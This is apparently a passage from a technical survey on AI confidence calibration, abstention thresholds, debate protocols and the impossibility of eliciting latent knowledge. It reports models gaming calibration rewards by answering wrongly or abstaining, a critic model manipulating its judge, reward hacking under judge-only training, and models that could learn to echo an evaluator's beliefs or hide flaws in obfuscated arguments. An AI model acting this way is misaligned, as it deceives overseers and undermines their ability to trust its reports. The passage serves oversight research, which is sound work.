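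The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone and with a separate classifier, a second model of the same size that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The new tasks are question sets that the model did not train on, six for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

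| Training data | Method | Right, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Right, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness alone, better of two classifiers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
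| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness alone | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness alone, better of two classifiers | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy very little on familiar tasks and greatly reduced the calibration error. The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its share of wrong answers, which is the error it would have if it always stated full confidence. The separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR, so RLCR's main practical advantage is that it needs only one model.

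RLCR's stated confidence was well calibrated but not very informative. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model gave the right one higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

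They also tried briefly training the mathematics model to imitate a stronger model's written analyses before its main training. This gave the best calibration on new tasks, with an error of 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training. The researchers suspect that the imitation training made the model forget some of what it knew.

### What models do when the reward can be exploited

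In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model gave up on realistic questions to protect its calibration, which Damani and colleagues' experiments had not shown. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a smaller model, with 13 rewards on four datasets. The table gives the share of right answers for seven of the rewards. "HotpotQA, gaps" is a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack one or both of the needed paragraphs, and DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems.

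| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Big-Math | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| ln s | ln(1 − s) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −(1 − s)² | −s² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 + ln s | ln(1 − s) | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
| 1 − 2(1 − s)² | −2s² | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| 1 − (1 − s)² | −s² | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
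| s | s + ln(1 − s) | 66.8% | 26.4% | 64.4% | 40.1% |

Models rewarded only with the logarithmic or the Brier score learned to answer wrongly almost every time, yet they would rank first if judged on calibration alone. On Big-Math, the model trained only on the Brier score had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0002, compared with 0.15 for the model trained with the RLCR reward (sixth row).

The rewards in the fourth and fifth rows include correctness but give it too little weight. On HotpotQA with gaps, the model trained with the doubled Brier term mostly stopped trying to answer harder questions. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% when neither of the two needed paragraphs was missing, and from 21% to 10% when both were missing. Some models trained with such rewards wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who looked only at the average on Big-Math or HotpotQA would have noticed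 little wrong.

On DeepMath, the model trained with the same reward got nothing right, even among the easiest third of the problems, where the model trained on correctness alone was right 53% of the time. This resembles abstention collapse. Under the doubled Brier term, the model should still attempt any problem it gets right more than half the time. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the model could still have solved such problems.

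The logarithmic score works if the developer limits it. Tan and colleagues had their model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted so that the lowest possible confidence was 1/202. They then reduced the weight of the logarithmic term to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With these limits, a right answer scored at least as high as a wrong one at every confidence the model could state. On all four datasets, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

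A reward with the right optimum can still train poorly. The reward in the last row of the table gives the right incentives, but accuracy on DeepMath was 16 percentage points lower than with correctness alone. This may be because a model gains little under this reward from improving on problems it rarely solves. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% adds 0.10 to the expected reward for correctness alone, 0.01 to the RLCR reward and about 0.005 to this one. The experiment does not show whether this caused the drop.

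Rewards that all have the right optimum can also lead to different errors in confidence. With the reward in the last row, a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, while the RLCR reward never subtracts more than 1. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalise overconfidence only lightly. On Big-Math, the most lenient of these produced a model whose average confidence was 18 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 2 for RLCR. A developer who expects imperfect calibration can therefore choose which kind of error to penalise more.

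### One stated confidence for many thresholds

The RLCR reward is equivalent to a test with a random threshold. The threshold t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an answer counts only if its stated confidence s is above t. A counted answer earns 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong, while an uncounted answer earns 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns s − s²/2 and a wrong one loses s²/2. Doubling these gives the RLCR rewards, 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that other ways of weighting the thresholds also give rewards with the right incentives.

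RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold, while a ternary reward trains it for only one. Suppose a model has an answer that is 70% likely to be right. If the model states that confidence, a quiz app that shows answers above 50% can display it, and a pharmacist who wants at least 90% can hide it. A model trained to abstain below 75% would withhold the answer from both, and the quiz app's designer could not recover it by changing a setting.

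The developer can also build a threshold into a confidence reward by deliberately giving correctness too little weight. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, setting w = (1 − t)λ makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t. For a threshold of 80%, w is 0.2 when λ is 1. Tan and colleagues give a more general construction, which subtracts one constant from the reward for right answers and another from the reward for wrong ones. They prove that the expected reward rises with p above a chosen point, but answering beats abstaining only at a higher value of p, which for the Brier score is twice the chosen one. The method also brings back the incentive that led the DeepMath model to stop giving right answers.

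### Trained abstention against later selection

A model that abstains could in principle adapt to each user if the prompt stated the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares this approach with choosing among finished answers. It uses one model, Qwen3-14B, and scores every method by the examiner's rule above, with 0 for abstaining. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85.

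To train abstention, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on 504 questions from TriviaQA, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompts. In three of the four versions of the training they compared, the reward used the threshold in the prompt, and in the fourth it always used 75%. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

When selection came later, the original model gave its best answer to every question, and a separate step estimated whether the answer was right. The method that used the least compute was to ask the original model whether its answer was true or false and compare the probabilities of the two words. The researchers also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, each marked right or wrong. They used 500 further questions to convert both methods' scores into calibrated probabilities. The system showed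 an answer only if its probability of being right was above the threshold.

The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of the NaturalQuestions search queries. The thresholds, 65% and 85%, had not appeared in training. The table gives averages over both thresholds, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Errors among answers |
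|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained abstention, fixed 75% reward | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Trained abstention, best version | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Model's own true-or-false estimate | −7.5 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.9 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| The same estimate, calibrated | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
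| Trained selector | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, using the selector led to more answered questions and fewer errors than using the calibrated estimate. Its advantage was 1.8 points per 100 questions, with a 99% interval from 1.0 to 2.6. Using the same 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the model's own estimate brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned to recognise right answers better.

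The trained policies barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. When it rose from 65% to 85%, the best version's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points, about as much as that of the version whose reward did not depend on the threshold. The same change halved the selector's coverage, from about 41% to 21%. A difficulty that Terven and colleagues describe may have contributed. Training compares each of the eight sampled responses to a question with the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out. The threshold affects the comparison only when the eight include both answers and abstentions.

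The results in the table are weaker evidence against trained abstention than they may appear. The selector learned from four times as many questions, and the researchers had not planned a direct test of the selector against the trained policies. Differences between the versions of reinforcement learning varied so much from seed to seed that none was conclusive. Reinforcement learning also took about 24 hours for 12 runs, compared with under 2 hours for three selector runs, so more compute might change the result. The study did not include a model trained to state its confidence, as in RLCR.

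### When the questions change

On NQ-Open, every method that answered questions scored worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 65%, at most 35% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At 85%, the limit was 15%, but 34% were wrong. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 85% on TriviaQA. But its probabilities were too high for the new questions, so too many wrong answers passed the threshold. A deployer with some marked answers to the new kind of question could recalibrate the scores, but Terven and colleagues deliberately kept the TriviaQA calibration.

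Strict grading explains some of the gap. The automatic grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed form. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT, they judged that 40 answers marked wrong were right, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4. The researchers had not chosen the responses to represent the whole test, so the true score could be somewhat above or below 0.

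RLCR was also less well calibrated on new tasks, where the calibration error of the model trained on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The total would be too high if, for example, a model gave 70% confidence to one birthday in one response and 60% to another birthday in the next. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, a further sign of overconfidence.

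Calibration can fail even when only the mix of familiar questions changes. Tan and colleagues' model trained with the RLCR reward looked well calibrated on Big-Math as a whole, with an average confidence of 69% and an accuracy of 67%. But it was underconfident on the easiest third of the problems and badly overconfident on the hardest third.

| Big-Math problems | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
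| Easiest third | 86% | 95% |
| Middle third | 72% | 75% |
| Hardest third | 50% | 31% |

If users use a calculator for the easy problems and bring only the hard ones to the model, its confidence will be about 19 points too high, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Setting the threshold from held-out questions

Conformal methods let a deployer use a model's stated confidence without assuming it is accurate. They treat it only as a score for ranking answers, and choose the threshold using questions with known answers that the developer kept out of training. Suppose a deployer has 500 such questions and wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most 5% of all questions. They pick the lowest threshold at which the system gives no more than 24 wrong answers to the 500, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 5%.

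To prove this, we add the next user's question to the 500. Even if the system gets it wrong, at most 25 of the 501 questions have a wrong answer at the chosen threshold. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that it is one of those 25 is at most 25/501. A complete proof also has to account for the deployer choosing the threshold without seeing the new question. Choosing it from all 501, with a limit of 25 errors, would give the same threshold or a lower one, so the deployer's threshold is at least as strict.

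The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 questions is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but held-out trivia questions followed by users' search queries do not, and neither do questions from users who gradually start to ask harder ones. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but a poor confidence score will make the system abstain more.

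Like the error bound in PQ learning, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. Terven and colleagues point out this difference, and their results show that it can be large. The selector gave wrong answers to 4.5% of all questions on TriviaQA and 4.1% on NQ-Open, so both results would meet a 5% limit. But on NQ-Open it answered so rarely that 43% of its answers were wrong.

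To check how often the answers users see are wrong, a deployer can choose a threshold and then test it on held-out questions. If the system answers 59 of them and gets all 59 right, the deployer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of its answers to such questions are wrong, since a system with a 5% error rate would get 59 right in a row less than 5% of the time. The test assumes that future questions come from the same source, so the deployer should draw the held-out questions from the product's own users and repeat the test when their questions change.

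## Debate between AI systems when no one can find the flaw

A deployer can set a threshold from held-out questions only if someone knows the answers. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a very large program is free of errors, nobody may be able to check an AI system's answer directly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems on such tasks through debate, in which two systems argue about an answer before a human judge and training rewards the winner.

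The debaters narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check without following the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check the version without reading the program.

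In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle questions whose full arguments are too long to read. But the 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without it, a debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

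Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself. The debater picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to be below X as above it, and makes two claims:

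1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know from the test that at least one claim is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, it could find the factors. If it guesses, its opponent can split the chosen range in two and make the same argument again. They can continue until the range contains a single number, which the judge can check by division. But only two of the more than 10⁶⁰⁰ numbers are factors, so the judge will almost certainly see a true claim.

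Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. In the physics debates, they found no comparable sign that identified the false arguments.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F"; otherwise, it is A. The debater can split both claims again similarly, using new statements. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the debater doesn't know which.

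The honest debater can only reply that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 1,024 steps. If the judge checks ten random claims in the false argument, there is a 99% chance that all ten are true.

### Why debaters should not simply try to win

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem with rewarding debaters only for winning. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater states 98%, and a dishonest one states 99.99%. The higher number looks better whenever the claim is true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their solution is to score debaters with a proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic score, and train them for the best average score instead of the most wins.

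| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of cases) | Score if false (2% of cases) | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.098 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.184 |

Debaters also need a way to state how claims are related. Suppose a debater knows that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% leaves out the fact that they conflict. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the debater make B's probability depend on A, so it can give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 0% if A is true.

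These changes make reporting honest probabilities the best strategy, but they do not solve the obfuscated argument problem. The honest probability for each of the 1,024 claims is still about 99.9%, so the judge can't use these probabilities to find the flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the flaw to defeat a false argument. A prover answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer, while an estimator only gives probabilities. Their main theorem originally contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. In the version of July 2026, the debate works as follows:

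1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The system draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims that together determine whether it is true.
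4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The system draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this value minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
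6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the current claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw in step 5.

Step 5 checks the estimator's consistency. If the estimator gave the current claim a probability of 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, a prover that said "too low" gains an average of 0.40 times a weight that increases with each round.

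### Why the estimator need not find the flaw

Suppose the prover defends a false claim that would be true only if ten subclaims were all true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so every subclaim gets a 90% chance of being true. The main claim is false whichever subclaim is false. The estimates are therefore consistent, and the prover gains nothing from the check.

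The prover must now choose a subclaim. Assume the judge can check it directly. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.10 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.90 when it is false, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns 0 on average. The prover can earn more only by identifying the false subclaim more often than chance. If it can do that, an estimator with the same knowledge can give that subclaim a lower probability. In the original form of debate, the opponent would have had to choose the false subclaim itself, with a 10% chance of being right in each round and a 0.001% chance of being right five rounds in a row.

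The example also shows why the estimator gives probabilities for combinations. Ten independent subclaims that each have a 90% probability would all be true 35% of the time, which contradicts the estimate of 0 for the main claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. In the proof, the estimator first treats all combinations as equally likely. It then adjusts its estimates whenever the prover can distinguish them from the truth, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. A prover that always lies then earns close to 0, however it constructs its arguments.

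This estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The adjustments also require the true answers, so nobody can build the estimator this way in practice. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but it still has to be found through training.

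### What stability means

An honest prover must also be able to earn a reward for a true claim. The theorem guarantees this if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, no matter which errors occur together.

For example, suppose the claim is that most of 12 studies support a drug, and eight of them do. If two of the eight are wrong, only six support it, which is not a majority. If a different pair is wrong each time, each of the eight is wrong only 25% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong every time. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4. A proof with 12 steps fails if any step is wrong, so its conclusion can be wrong every time even if each step is wrong only a twelfth of the time, and ρ is 12.

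To see why the honest prover needs stability, suppose a true claim has ten true subclaims, all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator can give the claim a probability of 0, then report that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a probability of 90%. This reduces its error from 100 percentage points on the claim to 10 on each subclaim, without any inconsistency. If it does this for five rounds, its final estimate is only 0.001 percentage points too low, and the prover receives 0.00001 when the judge rules. If the designer sets ρ to 4, the prover would have received 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, against an honest estimator.

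The dishonest estimator responds to this true claim the same way the honest estimator responds to the obfuscated argument. The protocol cannot distinguish a fragile proof from a false argument with one hidden flaw, so it does not reliably reward either. In a stable argument, small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An estimator that starts with a false probability therefore has to contradict itself or the judge by a larger amount, and the higher weights in later rounds ensure that the penalty exceeds what it gained by lying. The guarantee against a lying prover doesn't require stability, because it depends only on the estimator's probabilities being indistinguishable from the truth.

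The designer could cover every argument by setting ρ to the number of subclaims, because a conclusion can be wrong only if at least one subclaim is wrong. But the honest prover's guaranteed payoff after d rounds is 1/ρ^(d+1). With ten subclaims and five rounds, that payoff is one millionth, so training would need at least as many debates as the full argument has parts.

### True claims that remain unproved

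When nobody can find a flaw, the estimator protects the judge by lowering its probabilities for the subclaims. This conservative adjustment moves the estimate towards the worst case, in which the conclusion is false. As with learners that must never make a mistake, this caution leaves some true claims unproved.

The prover must answer yes or no, but the developer can abstain on the whole system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked. If that payoff is below what honest, stable arguments would get, the developer should not rely on the prover's answers.

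They consider stability a reasonable requirement for human judgements, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to proof-checking software, because proofs often depend on every step. Claims that rest on many pieces of evidence suit debate better, but they also have many subclaims. For the 12 studies, the factor in the bound on the estimator's computation is about 69 billion.

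Barnes discussed the 2025 version in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary for other researchers. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have avoided false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might contain a hidden flaw. She and Christiano had described the difficulty of telling flawed arguments apart from correct ones, and she thought the protocol did not solve their examples. She also noted that stability excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate.

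Irving agreed with Barnes and said he hoped to see more experiments with people. Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still matter to most people who knew of the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens only the ability to prove true claims. Barnes is right that the protocol leaves the original problem open, but it does more than a judge who ignores suspicious arguments, because it removes the reward for obfuscation without anyone having to recognise when an argument is obfuscated.

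Barnes suggested looking for a protocol that shows whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. For example, a debater who understands the proof behind a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed step is wrong. If that debater finds no error, that is evidence the proof is correct, but the same debater's failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that the number is prime.

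In the same discussion, Irving acknowledged two further limits. The estimator's knowledge must roughly match the prover's, so the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model. Human judges may also make systematic errors, such as treating every positive-sounding claim as probable, and a prover could exploit those errors.

Establishing that an argument is stable can also be hard. The 2025 version showed how to build stable arguments from independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed note, calculates that if the pieces' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, any number of pieces is worth at most 100 independent ones. The July 2026 definition no longer assumes independence, but the prover still has to find an argument that meets it.

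### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model judged whether the subclaims were true, and the estimator learned from these verdicts through the Brier score.

Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably with training. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

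Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and how models learn, not just to scale. Their experiment can't establish that the mismatch is a cause, because it used only small models and short debates. It also did not test obfuscated arguments, since the models failed to learn even without them.

Simpler debates have worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe work at Google DeepMind in which one model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a third acts as judge. When they trained a model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its accuracy rose and then fell as it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and then levelled off. Training on verdicts alone had a lower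 peak accuracy than training on the true answers, and debate closed about 45% of that gap.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge, for example by writing in capitals and announcing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The researchers had to limit the length of its criticism because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit.

The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate did better when the judge was above a certain ability level.

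### Why feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Even if debate always produced the right verdict in training, the developer would not know how the model would answer questions outside training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a model honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, whether or not that answer is true. They compare an honest model with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would believe.

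Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An honest model and an evaluation simulator can both receive the full reward. If they are later given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest model labels it incorrect, but the simulator labels it correct.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator under three conditions:

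- The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method has no preference among models that perform optimally in the training situations.

The training objective is not well-posed, because both models are optimal and the feedback cannot distinguish between them, as with the unseen board position. The problem is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict. Under some further technical conditions, every optimal model is then an evaluation simulator, because a model scores higher by repeating the evaluator's mistakes.

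The framework assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and understand questions in the same way, and that the model is not mistaken about what it observes. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. In practice, a training method might favour either honest models or simulators.

This does not contradict the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, which covers average performance on questions from the training source. Debate could help an evaluator judge more questions correctly, but the impossibility theorem still applies if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation.

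In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the model must always give a best guess rather than answer "I don't know". But a similar argument applies to a ternary reward. The table compares a model that reports what it knows with one that reports what the evaluator believes, assuming both abstain when too unsure.

| Situation | Reports what it knows | Reports what the evaluator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right, model knows the answer | Right answer | Right answer |
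| Evaluator right, model does not know the answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Evaluator wrong, model knows the answer and the evaluator's belief | Right answer | Evaluator's wrong answer |
| Evaluator wrong, model knows only the evaluator's belief | "I don't know" | Evaluator's wrong answer |

If the evaluator is always right in training, then training includes only the first two situations, and the two models behave identically there. So a developer who sees a model admit ignorance on questions with known answers cannot conclude that it will do the same on questions no one can check.

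Rewarding "I don't know" on questions whose answers can't be checked does not solve this. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model knows the answer, so it has to give the same reward either way. The model could earn this reward by learning to recognise such questions and abstaining on all of them, including those it could answer.

To teach the difference, the developer needs evidence, other than the model's answers, of what the model knows. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Che and colleagues read confidence from a model's internal state, but this is not enough on its own because they trained the confidence estimate on questions with known answers.
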